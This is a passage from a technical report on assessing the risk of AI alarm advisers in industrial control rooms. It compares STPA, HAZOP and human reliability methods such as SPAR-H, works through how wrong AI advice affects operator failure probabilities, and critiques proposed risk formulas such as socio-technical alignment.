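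The wrong diagnosis goes back to a model update six weeks earlier, when the supplier retrained the model on the previous year's alarm records. One temperature sensor had failed repeatedly that year, and most of the high-temperature alarms were false. Maintenance has since replaced the sensor, but nobody told the supplier, so the model still associates the alarm with a bad sensor. Management approved the update because the acceptance test showed an increase in average accuracy over all alarm floods.

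Everyone in this example followed their instructions. Maintenance fixed the sensor, the update passed its test and the operator considered the suggested cause. The problem was what the instructions left out, and the analyst can turn these omissions into requirements. For example, the main screen should show the cooling flow next to any diagnosis of a faulty temperature sensor. Maintenance should tell the supplier about new sensors, the acceptance test should count dangerous alarm floods separately, and operators should practise with wrong diagnoses.

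The analyst must also look for correct actions that have no effect. Suppose the operator does cut the feed, but the valve sticks. If the adviser's ranking takes account of the command to the valve but not the valve's actual position, the alarm may drop off the main screen just when the operator needs it.

### How good the evidence for STPA is

The process industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow or too much pressure. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant, to be the best comparison of HAZOP with STPA. An experienced team had carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The HAZOP team had not identified one contributing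 factor, the need for a gas supply valve to close when another unit tripped.

An STPA team then analysed the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and used only information from before the plant opened. They identified the causes and corrections that the company had discovered through the incident, although they knew the plant less well and had less than half the people and less than half the time.

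The study is good evidence that STPA can find design gaps that a competent HAZOP team has missed, but it covers one system at one plant, and this account comes from Leveson, who developed STPA. She acknowledges that most published comparisons are weak and that such work in the process industry has only begun. STPA is much more common in aviation, defence and car making.

Published accounts differ on how much effort STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write that it has proved much cheaper than traditional methods, while *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both may be right, since experts may work quickly while beginners struggle. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios of the fourth step, partly because new users may get stuck there. Different analysts may also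 arrive at different lists, which is a problem for all methods of this kind.

STPA helps to complete the list of scenarios in the risk triplet, but it does not estimate how likely each one is. The list for the alarm adviser includes a lost cooling pump and a sticking valve, and a manager cannot use STPA alone to decide which to spend money on first.

Published work on control rooms has used parts of the method. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) reports interim progress on a version for designing the systems that gather and present information in American nuclear plants. In their work on hydrogen refuelling, Flehmig and colleagues (2026) cite STPA and draw a control structure with the operators, the AI, the components that check it and the independent shutdown. They call their design a starting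 point for a repeated risk assessment. Their diagram corresponds to the second step of STPA. An assessor would use the third and fourth steps to find out what the operators might do with a wrong forecast.

### Two other ways to study the work

Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from how people do their everyday work. An analyst watches and interviews them, then divides the work into functions such as "acknowledge alarms" or "send someone to check the pump". Each function has an output, and can also have an input, preconditions, resources, time limits and controls, such as a procedure. The analyst links each function's output to these aspects of other functions, then asks how the outputs normally vary and what happens when several vary at once.

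In a large flood of alarms, the alarm adviser might suggest the cause a little late. By then the operator has begun a diagnosis and sent a field worker to the wrong pump, and the radio channel is busy. Each of these events is ordinary, but together they may use up the time available to cut the feed. FRAM maps such connections. It is good at showing how work differs from the procedure, which an STPA analyst working from documents could miss. However, it has no fixed list of ways an action can go wrong, gives no likelihoods, and shows lines of authority less clearly than a control structure does, and its map can become too large to read.

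Cognitive work analysis grew out of research by Rasmussen and his colleagues, and Kim Vicente later set it out as a full method. The analyst starts with the purpose of the plant and the physical laws that limit it, then studies the tasks, the possible strategies for doing them, how work is divided among people and machines, and the skills people need. A central tool is a diagram that links the plant's purposes to individual pumps and valves through functions such as removing heat.

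This approach is most useful for designing displays. An operator who can see that the reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes has a reason to doubt a diagnosis of "faulty temperature sensor", even in a disturbance that neither the designers nor the AI supplier foresaw. But the approach only describes what the work requires and what is possible. It does not list accidents, so an assessor would still need STPA or something similar to find out how a model update could mislead the operator.

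In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) use a related method, the Joint Control Framework, for electricity grid operators. They examine how the requirements for people and AI to work together change with the timeframe of a decision, and propose collaboration patterns and screen guidelines for each timeframe. The timeframe would also matter for the alarm adviser, because an operator who has an hour can compare several explanations, while one who has two minutes may need to see only the reading that would prove the adviser wrong.

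### How operators and AI go wrong together

Analysts looking for loss scenarios can draw on decades of research into how people use automation. Much of the measured evidence comes from aviation and medicine, so analysts can use the figures as a guide to what can happen in a control room, but not to estimate how often it will.

Operators can over-rely on an AI in two ways. They make an error of omission when they do nothing because the AI has raised no alert, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on the review of nuclear safety documents, reports that even experts do this, though less than novices.

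People check advice less the longer it has been correct, and long runs of correct advice are common. If an adviser is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an operator has a better than one in three chance of seeing twenty correct diagnoses in a row.

Stein cites a randomised study in which clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice improved their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice reduced it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without them. Operators may therefore need other protection against an alarm adviser's mistakes, even when it explains its advice.

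Operators' predictions of how they would react to bad advice are also unreliable. Stein describes flight simulator research in which pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so when the alert came. Training people with deliberate automation failures works better than only telling them that the automation can fail, but it does not remove the bias.

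The opposite failure is to ignore justified advice. Ringstad and colleagues list low trust as a reason operators reject AI systems, and false warnings are an obvious way to lose trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 disturbances are dangerous. An AI system warns of nine of them, but also gives false warnings for 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. Only about 15% of its warnings are then real, so an operator who ignored them all would be right most of the time but would miss nine dangerous disturbances. At Moerdijk, the operators disregarded alarms because they expected them during a start-up. A supplier can reduce false warnings by making the system less sensitive, but the system will then miss more real dangers, and so will an operator who takes the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

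Operators may also receive conflicting guidance. For example, the adviser may name a faulty sensor while the emergency procedure for a high temperature requires the operator to cut the feed. The operator then has to decide which to follow and may lose time. Designers in process control have overlooked such conflicts. In the fertiliser study, Jamal and colleagues found that the HAZOP had not adequately considered conflicting commands, such as a condition that sets off an automatic trip and also leads a person to open a valve by hand. This finding is about the design and doesn't show how operators resolve a conflict, but it gives the analyst a good reason to compare the adviser's possible outputs with the written procedures before installation.

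Loss of situation awareness is harder to see, because the operator may be performing well at the time. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Operators develop much of it while searching for the cause of a problem, so they may develop less when the AI supplies the cause. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* found that AI support in a simulated control room could improve performance and reduce workload, but that situation awareness might fall as operators came to depend on the AI. Operators are then poorly placed to notice a wrong diagnosis or to continue if the AI stops working.

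Skill disappears more slowly. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they do not use, and this applies to diagnosis as well as manual control. Stein points to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew did not make the manual recovery needed. He warns against blaming automation alone for that accident, and a single crash cannot show how fast a skill fades. In a control room, daily use of an AI adviser hides the loss of skill. Unless operators sometimes work without it, the company will see normal performance until the adviser is wrong or unavailable. Stein recommends regular exercises without AI for safety reviewers, much as Bainbridge recommended manual practice for operators.

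When responsibility is unclear, a wrong output can go unchecked. The operator assumes that the supplier has tested the model, the supplier's contract leaves the decision to the operator, and the shift supervisor assumes that the two of them are dealing with any errors. Ringstad and colleagues mention confusion over roles and loss of accountability as risks when a company introduces AI. Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In experiments that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission, but having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection.

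In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq twice fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis found that the crews had trusted the classification too much, but it traced this to the system's development, the training and the organisation's culture. An STPA of the alarm adviser would likewise have to trace causes from the operator who leaves the feed open back to the people who wrote the acceptance test and planned the training.

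## Estimating whether the operator will respond correctly

An assessor can use STPA to find out that an operator might leave a catalyst feed open, and why. The risk triplet also includes a likelihood, which assessors usually get from human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a defined task. They then put the estimate into an event tree, a diagram that traces one initiating event through successive successes and failures to its possible outcomes.

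A well-known example is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its main report appeared in 2005, and Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explained how to apply the method in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in the judgements that go into it.

### From a base value to a probability

This example uses the same imaginary reactor, but with the alarm adviser switched off for now. The cooling water fails during an alarm flood, and the operator has ten minutes to close the catalyst feed.

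The analyst first defines what should prompt the operator to act, what the operator has to do and by when, and what counts as failure. SPAR-H gives no guidance on defining the task, and Whaley and colleagues assume that someone has already done it. They ask the analyst to decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, though nearly every control room task involves both. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking, even a simple decision to act, while "action" covers only the carrying out, such as pressing a button.

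Each part has a base probability of failure, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst adjusts these for eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes, which include management and communication. A factor keeps a multiplier of 1 unless the analyst has good evidence that it affects this particular task. These are some of the multipliers for diagnosis in the 2005 report:

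| Factor | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Available time | Extra | 0.1 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| Interface | Good | 0.5 |
| Interface | Poor | 10 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading | 50 |

The probability of failure is

P = B × M

where B is the base value and M the product of the eight multipliers. If the analyst judges that stress is high, the problem moderately complex and the interface poor, M is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 and the diagnosis fails with a probability of 0.40. Pressing the button under high stress adds another 0.002.

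With several bad factors, P can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

P = B × M / (B × (M − 1) + 1)

If time were also barely adequate, M would be 400 and the simple formula would give 4. The corrected value is 0.80.

The 2005 report requires the correction whenever three or more factors are adverse, whereas Whaley and colleagues apply it only if the result would otherwise be above 1. For the operator with M = 40, the 2005 rule gives 0.29 and the later one 0.40. Whaley and colleagues also tell analysts not to count one influence twice, noting that stress often results from complexity. An analyst who dropped stress for that reason would have M = 20 and a probability of 0.20. Careful analysts could therefore report probabilities that differ by a factor of two for the same operator at the same screen.

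A warning system is more likely to improve available time than any other factor. The analyst compares the time available with the time the task needs. If there is too little time, SPAR-H treats failure as certain. If there is just enough, the multiplier is 10, and with a small margin it is 1. A warning 12 minutes ahead, like those at Port Arthur, could take an operator from too little time to a small margin. The multiplier of 0.1 for extra time would not normally apply, because the 2005 report limits it to diagnoses with more than 30 minutes available.

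Next, the analyst asks whether one failure makes another more likely. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, a task that would fail with probability P on its own fails with probability (1 + P)/2 after an earlier failure. If an operator has a 0.05 chance of failing at each of two tasks considered separately, the chance of failing at both is 0.0025 with zero dependence and about 0.026 with high dependence, which is about ten times as high.

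Whaley and colleagues consider dependence between whole tasks the exception. It needs a psychological reason, normally a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. The possible reasons they list include misleading feedback, disbelief in the instruments, and a disturbance that looks like a familiar one. An AI adviser that wrongly reports a sensor fault could easily cause the first two. New information, such as a call from a field worker, can correct the mistaken understanding and so remove the dependence.

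Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single estimate of the probability of operator error should go below 0.00001. They note that a man in his forties has roughly a one in a million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so it is hard to believe that an operator would fail less often than that. For tasks after an accident has begun, they expect values between 0.1 and 0.0001.

These limits matter for any claim that the operator will catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI answers correctly 94% of the time and the required failure rate is around one in a million, as in Bye's figures, the operator could miss no more than one wrong answer in 60,000. Even the lowest error probability in the usual SPAR-H range is higher, at one in 10,000.

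Oil and gas companies can't use the nuclear values unchanged, because their control rooms, tasks and accidents are different. A Norwegian research project therefore adapted SPAR-H for the petroleum industry. The resulting method, Petro-HRA, is set out in *The Petro-HRA Guideline* from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), where Bye works. Analysts mainly use it within a quantitative risk analysis of a whole installation, to assess what operators do once an accident sequence has started. Unlike SPAR-H, it includes a procedure for identifying and modelling the tasks before calculating probabilities. The project also revised the performance shaping factors, proposing, for example, a new level for interfaces so bad that nobody could reasonably expect the operator to succeed.

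### Adding advice that may be wrong

An operator who receives a correct diagnosis is in a different situation from one who receives a wrong diagnosis, so the analyst needs a separate estimate for each. If p is the chance that the advice is right, R the chance of failure given right advice and W the chance of failure given wrong advice, then

F = p × R + (1 − p) × W

where F is the overall chance that the operator fails.

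Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator fails 5% of the time without AI, 2% of the time with right advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. The results are:

| AI is right | Operator fails |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.024 |
| 95% | 0.039 |
| 92% | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.058 |
| No AI | 0.050 |

The break-even accuracy is (W − U)/(W − R), where U is the chance of failure without AI. Here it is about 0.92, so an adviser that is right nine times in ten would make this operator less reliable.

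The AI's break-even accuracy depends heavily on W, the rate at which operators follow wrong advice into failure. To do no net harm, the AI would have to be right at least 83% of the time if W were 20%, and about 96% of the time if W were 70%.

SPAR-H leads to an even stricter requirement. An analyst might treat right advice as a good interface (multiplier 0.5) and wrong advice as a misleading one (multiplier 50). If all other conditions are normal, the probability that the diagnosis fails is then 0.01 without AI, 0.005 with right advice and 0.50 with wrong advice. The AI would have to be right 99% of the time just to match the failure rate without it. This is probably too strict, because the multiplier of 50 is meant for missing or inaccurate instruments, and an operator who gets wrong advice can still check it against good instruments. Still, the result suggests that 0.40 is not an absurd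 value for W.

The formula also shows what happens when two barriers depend on the same advice. Take two operator tasks, such as cutting the feed and later isolating the section, and use the invented numbers for both. Assume that the only link between them is the adviser's diagnosis. Without AI, the operator fails at both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the probability is

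0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.40² ≈ 0.0084

The probability of failure on each task has fallen from 0.05 to 0.039, but the probability of failing both has more than tripled. An analyst who multiplied 0.039 by 0.039 would get 0.0015 and wrongly conclude that the AI had reduced the risk of a serious accident that requires both failures.

Average accuracy can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 disturbances are ordinary and 50 are rare and dangerous, and that the AI is right in 97% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the dangerous ones. Its average accuracy is still about 95%, and the average chance of failure is 0.038, almost the same as before. But in the dangerous disturbances, the chance of failure is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.172, more than three times the 0.05 without AI.

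In practice, operators without AI would also do worse in a rare upset than on an ordinary day. If they failed 20% of the time in such upsets, an adviser with these figures would still help. The analyst must therefore estimate all four quantities for each accident scenario. A supplier's average accuracy over all alarms is of little use for this, and plants have few records of dangerous upsets from which to calculate p.

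W may also rise as the AI improves, because operators check a reliable adviser less. The improvement can still reduce F. If the AI in the example improved from 95% to 99% and operators then failed whenever its diagnosis was wrong, F would be 0.030, which is still lower than 0.039. But tasks in which both barriers depend on the AI would look worse, since every wrong diagnosis would now defeat both.

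An AI can also fail to give a warning when it should. If operators have come to wait for warnings, the analyst should count a missed warning as wrong advice. If they still check for problems themselves, a missed warning is closer to having no AI.

### Whether the existing methods still apply

Bye expects most existing methods to still work when AI is involved, because they start from the person. He accepts that digital controls and automation can create new ways to fail that analysts must include, but his answer to whether AI adds more is "Maybe not". Bye knows these methods well and has a stake in them, as he is the first-named author of the Petro-HRA guideline cited on IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project*.

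IDHEAS-ECA, a newer American method, supports his argument. The NRC describes it as dividing a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. An analyst identifies how each could fail and which conditions would make failure more likely. An operator who believes a wrong diagnosis has failed at understanding, whether the diagnosis came from a colleague, a broken gauge or a language model.

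*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that digital control rooms have produced new kinds of error, such as getting lost among screens or mistaking the mode a control is in. It also objects that analysts calculate error probabilities offline, although an operator's workload and time pressure change from minute to minute. The paper presents a system that continuously estimates the operator's chance of error and uses the estimate to limit what an AI may do.

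In NuHF-Claw, a neural network reads plant data and identifies what has happened. Another component finds the matching procedure and translates it into the clicks an operator would have to make. A simulated operator, based on an established computer model of human perception, memory and movement, then goes through these clicks to estimate how long they take. Meanwhile, a language model follows IDHEAS-ECA to estimate the chance of a mistake in thinking from the conditions in the control room. The system combines this with the chance of running out of time. If the result is above a set limit, the AI may only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve any action.

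In the time calculation, the time needed varies around a typical value, with a spread taken from NRC guidance. If the simulated operator typically needs five minutes, the chance of responding too late is about 5% with eight minutes available and below 0.1% with 12 minutes. These probabilities are more informative than SPAR-H's few levels, as long as the typical time is right.

Xiao and colleagues tried the system on a full-scale simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using a shutdown procedure. Their description of the experiment says that three graduate students each spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task and together produced about three hours of data, but three people could have produced two hours at most. The discussion of the results mentions six participants, which would fit the three hours better.

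The students had an incentive to work fast, and they marked each step on a card before and after doing it. The system correctly identified the event as the loss of an electrical connection to the generator. It estimated a workload of about 56 out of 100 for the busiest of three operator roles, and 33 and 37 for the others. Xiao and colleagues report that the estimated times closely matched the recorded cursor movements and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates, but they do not give the questionnaire scores.

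Their results include no case of the system restraining an unsafe recommendation, although they conclude that the experiment showed this. They did not test licensed operators, compare performance with and without the system, or give anyone wrong advice, and they report no measured error rates to check the calculated ones against. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the software can follow a procedure on a simulator and predict roughly how long a student needs to carry it out.

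Speed is another problem. The language model's part of the calculation takes up to 150 seconds. In the last minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, about 60 alarms arrived every 150 seconds. Xiao and colleagues recognise that the system has to become much faster.

If the neural network identifies the wrong event, the system will choose the wrong procedure, and the simulated operator and the risk estimate will both start from that procedure. The only remaining protection is then the requirement for the operator's approval, and how well that works depends on W, which nobody measured.

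The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because NuHF-Claw itself uses a method that starts from the person. Xiao and colleagues mainly want to calculate more often. Bye is probably right that the existing categories can describe failures with AI, but this does not make the old numbers valid for control rooms with AI. Live and paper estimates both need valid numbers.

### What the simulator data support

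Some of the most relevant measurements come from the NRC's research programme, which uses a simulator of a pressurised water reactor. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 31 people with no experience of nuclear plants followed an emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating current. Conventional automation, not AI, assessed each step, and the participant approved or rejected its assessment. The experimenters made the automation wrong on six of the 45 steps in each run, so it was right 87% of the time. Participants knew that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

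Each participant completed two runs, one with more precise pointers to the right instrument. The average accuracy over both was:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject a suggested change in power | 97% |
| Check the state of an instrument | 94% |
| Operate a control | 92% |
| Watch one gauge for five minutes | 83% |
| Watch twelve other gauges in the background, without help | 58% |

Nobody did the procedure without automation, so the experiment gives no value for U. Watkins and colleagues recorded how often participants accepted a wrong assessment but don't report it.

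Their averages set an upper limit on W for two of the tasks. In the checking task, participants got 5.6% of 17 steps wrong, or about 0.95 steps per run. The automation was wrong on two of the 17. Even if every mistake was on those two steps, participants accepted at most about 47% of the wrong assessments. The same reasoning gives a limit of 27% for the power changes. The true figures could be much lower.

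So the invented value of 0.40 is possible for the checking task and too high for the power changes. But errors were easy to spot in both tasks, because a participant could look at the instrument or see that a suggested rate was above the fixed limit of 50 megawatts per minute. An operator who wants to reject an AI's explanation of an alarm flood has no such simple test, so W could well be higher there. On the other hand, an experienced operator knows far more about the plant than these participants did. Earlier experiments in the programme found that novices and former operators reported similar workloads on simple tasks, but Watkins and colleagues caution that this may not extend to trust in automation.

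They suggest that analysts might add dependence on automation as a performance shaping factor that varies with the task. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the large difference they found between tasks comes partly from using different formulas. They report that participants depended on the automation in 94% of checking steps but only 47% of the steps in which they watched one gauge. For checking and power changes, their formula for dependence is the same as the one for accuracy, so it counts a participant who correctly rejected a wrong assessment as having depended on the automation. For the other two tasks, the formula counts only correct responses made through the procedure software.

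Participants missed about four out of ten signals on the background gauges, although they rated their overall workload at only about 17 out of 100. SPAR-H analysts look for too much stress and too little time, and would probably have found neither. Watkins and colleagues think that analysts may need to take more account of lapses in attention when automation leaves people with little to do. Such lapses are a known human weakness, which fits Bye's argument about categories, but an analyst who used the base values would have greatly underestimated how often these novices missed signals.

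*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared different degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. Performance was best overall with high automation and with an arrangement in which the operator consents to the computer's actions. This ranking can help a designer choose between arrangements, but it does not provide the failure probabilities that an event tree needs.

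A company will therefore usually have to measure W with its own operators, and a small trial leaves a wide range of plausible values. Suppose that 20 operators each receive one wrong diagnosis in a simulator, and eight of them follow it into failure. The best estimate is 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.64. With the other invented values unchanged, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Repeating the trial with the same people would narrow the calculated range but not the real uncertainty, because operators who have just caught the AI in a mistake will check its next diagnosis more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

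## Putting human and organisational conditions into the expression of risk

A simulator trial gives a failure probability for one group of operators, with the training they have had and the screens they use. If the company halves the training or starts blaming operators for unnecessary shutdowns, that probability will change, even though the AI and the plant stay the same. The risk triplet has no separate term for such conditions. Analysts can multiply the whole risk by a factor for them, include them in the likelihoods of particular events, or state alongside the estimate how much is known about these conditions.

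### A multiplier for the whole system

Flehmig and colleagues propose a new variable, socio-technical alignment (STA), and place it in front of the set of triplets:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, i = 1 … n

They define STA as an estimate of how harmoniously the AI, the operators and the organisation's processes interact and how far they share an objective. Its value is greater than 0 and at most 2. At 1, the alignment is sufficient and has no effect on the risk. Values below 1 reduce the risk and values above 1 increase it. A high STA therefore means poor alignment, though the name makes it easy to assume the opposite.

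The variable has three parts:

STA = f(T, H, O)

| Part | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Technical (T) | How transparent the AI is, including whether the AI or its developers explain its task, inner workings, operating environment and limitations |
| Human (H) | The operators' competence, relevant prior knowledge and trust in the system |
| Organisational (O) | The strength of the safety culture and the quality of the training |

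Flehmig and colleagues expect assessors to combine numerical measures with qualitative judgement, but they provide no scales. Trust would be particularly hard to score because more trust does not always mean less risk. Operators who trust an unreliable AI system are more dangerous than operators who doubt it, so assessors would have to compare the operators' trust with the system's actual reliability.

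The function f is also unspecified, except that all three parts must be aligned for STA to fall below 1. This condition rules out the most obvious candidates, the average and the product. If an assessor scores the parts on the same scale as STA and gives a plant 0.6 for technology, 0.8 for people and 1.5 for a weak safety culture, the average is 0.97 and the product is 0.72, so both would lower the plant's estimated risk despite its culture. Taking the worst score gives 1.5 and satisfies the condition, but better training would then make no difference to STA until the culture improved.

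No data or argument supports the upper limit of 2, and the limit makes the scale lopsided. An assessor could use an STA of 0.01 to claim that good alignment makes a plant 100 times safer, while the worst alignment could only double the risk. A cautious scale would let poor alignment raise the risk by more than good alignment could lower it. Doubling also looks too little for a bad case, given that SPAR-H multiplies the chance of a failed diagnosis by 50 when instrument readings are misleading.

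The multiplication itself needs an interpretation, because Flehmig and colleagues write only that the sign "indicates interaction". If STA multiplied the consequences, a fire that kills three people would kill six because the operators had poor training. It makes more sense to multiply the likelihoods, but this causes trouble too. Take the imaginary fuel terminal again, where operators miss one leak in ten, and suppose that poor training doubles that share. The table gives the yearly frequencies:

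| Scenario | Before | With STA = 2 | With twice as many missed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stops the transfer | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Operator misses the leak, shutdown works | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Operator misses the leak, shutdown fails, fire | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| All leaks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

STA gives the right frequency for the fire. But it also doubles the estimated number of hose leaks, which the control room's training does not affect, and it raises the estimated frequency of successful responses when that frequency should fall.

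A single multiplier also leaves the order of the scenarios unchanged, which matters when a manager has to decide what to fix first. Suppose that a sudden hose rupture, too fast for any operator to respond to, could also cause a fire at the terminal, with a frequency of 0.00015 a year compared with 0.0001 for the missed leak. If poor training doubles the missed leaks, their fires rise to 0.0002 a year and training becomes the more urgent problem. An STA of 2 instead doubles both frequencies, to 0.0003 for the rupture and 0.0002 for the missed leak, so the manager would still buy new hoses first.

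Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties. They describe the variable as intentionally simplified, so that people can use it, and as a basis for later refinement. Their open problems include the lack of data, the expertise needed to judge the three parts, and whether to weight them equally. The plan for later refinement is a reasonable answer to the objection about the missing function, since later work could supply one. It doesn't solve the ranking problem, because even a perfect function would return one number for the whole system. STA can still change the ranking of two designs for the same plant if each design has its own value, as in their hydrogen case.

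They compare their proposal with a formula from Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Here h is a hazardous event, P(h) is its probability, and the sum runs over all such events. Because each event has its own exposure and vulnerability, these factors can change the ranking. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) illustrates a shorter version of the formula with a chemical leak. Using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from where people live reduces exposure, and giving workers protective clothing reduces vulnerability. The paper calls its equation "notional" and, like Flehmig and colleagues, uses the multiplication sign only to indicate interaction.

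It is possible to give the signs an exact meaning. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an online textbook, writes the factors as conditional probabilities:

p = P(N | E, H) × P(E | H) × P(H)

H is the hazard, E is the exposure of people to it, and N is the number of resulting deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toxic cloud escapes once in 1,000 years, that a field worker is in its path 20% of the time, and that an exposed worker dies in 10% of cases. The chance of a death is then 0.00002 a year. If an AI warning gives operators time to call the worker back, so that exposure falls to 5%, the chance drops to 0.000005 a year.

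The formula thus has a definite place for one benefit of a warning. It is less helpful when an operator follows bad advice and so causes the escape. That possibility belongs in P(H), but the analyst could use the formula without considering it. Flehmig and colleagues reasonably object that the textbook's equation does not explicitly capture socio-technical attributes.

### Factors for management before AI

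They make the same objection to every other method they reviewed. They looked at general risk management standards, AI standards, textbooks and recent papers, and found no mathematical expression of risk that explicitly includes socio-technical attributes. They call the review targeted rather than exhaustive and accept that a general claim would need a wider review. Their search terms, such as "AI risk evaluation" and "socio-technical safety", were unlikely to turn up older work on refineries and offshore platforms.

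One example is API 581, the American Petroleum Institute's method for deciding how often to inspect equipment. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Overview*, a handbook page from a supplier of inspection software, gives its formula, which in simpler notation is

Risk = G × D × M × C

G is a generic failure frequency from industry data, D is a factor for damage that changes over time, M is a factor for the quality of management, and C is the consequence of a failure. According to Cenosco's *FMS (Management Systems Factor)* (2024), the software calculates M, which ranges from 0.1 to 10, from a questionnaire score. The same pipe could therefore be rated 100 times more likely to fail at the worst-managed plant than at the best.

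Safety auditors have used similar factors for whole sites. By 1992 an audit technique called MANAGER was producing a "management factor" for companies that ran similar plants. In PRIMA, a later technique, the audit result modifies the generic failure rates in a quantitative risk assessment. Basri applied PRIMA to three sites for a PhD thesis and rated one poor, one average and one good. The factor differed about tenfold between the poor site and the good one, but it was based on audit results rather than accident records, so the difference does not establish that the poor site had ten times as many failures.

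Explicit multipliers for organisational conditions are therefore decades old, and API 581 allows poor management to increase a failure frequency five times as much as STA could. However, these factors cover less than STA because they describe how well a company manages its plant, not whether operators understand an AI system or trust it too much. The finding of Flehmig and colleagues is wrong as a general statement about risk analysis but may well hold for methods designed for AI.

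### Conditions inside the likelihoods

Offshore analysts in Norway had a different reason to bring in people and organisation. *Activity based risk analysis for process plant operations* (2016), a process safety conference paper, reports that around half of gas leaks are related to work on the plant by operations or maintenance staff. Yet the standard analysis calculated leak frequency from the amount of equipment alone. Two platforms with the same number of valves would get the same frequency, even if staff on one opened the equipment twice as often. Human work affected the figures only through the historical leak records.

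The Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis project, BORA, tried to correct this. Sklet, in a thesis on the part of the method that deals with hydrocarbon releases, names the effect of human and organisational factors as one of two weak points in existing quantitative analyses that it could improve. Analysts start from an industry average and adjust it for each event:

P = P₀ × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ)

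P₀ is the average probability of the event, each w is the weight of one condition, and each Q depends on how good that condition is at the installation. The weights add up to 1.

Zhen, Vinnem and colleagues explain how to calculate Q in *Quantitative risk modelling of maintenance work on major offshore process equipment*. Experts score each condition from A, the best standard in the industry, through C, the average, to F, the worst practice. They also estimate the lowest and highest values the probability could take. For an A, Q is the lowest value divided by the average probability. For a C, it is 1, and for an F, it is the highest value divided by the average probability. The values of Q for the other scores lie on straight lines between these points. In one illustration, Zhen and colleagues set the limits at a tenth and ten times the average probability.

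BORA's authors designed it for leaks and the barriers against them, but the arithmetic would work for a control room. Suppose that operators at an average fuel terminal miss 10% of leaks, and that experts put the limits at 2% and 50%. Q then runs from 0.2 to 5. With invented weights and scores, the calculation for one terminal is:

| Condition | Weight | Score | Q | Weight × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
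| Interface | 0.4 | B | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Training | 0.4 | E | 3.67 | 1.47 |
| Time pressure | 0.2 | C | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to 1.91, so operators at this terminal would miss about 19% of leaks. The fire becomes nearly twice as frequent, successful responses become rarer, and the number of leaks stays the same. The manager can also see from the table that training accounts for most of the increase.

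A later model, Risk OMT, extends BORA. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011), a technical description for students, sets out two levels of conditions. First-level conditions, such as time pressure, directly affect the probability of an event, while second-level conditions, such as how well managers organise tasks, affect those on the first level. The model treats the true condition as uncertain and an expert's score as only an observation of it.

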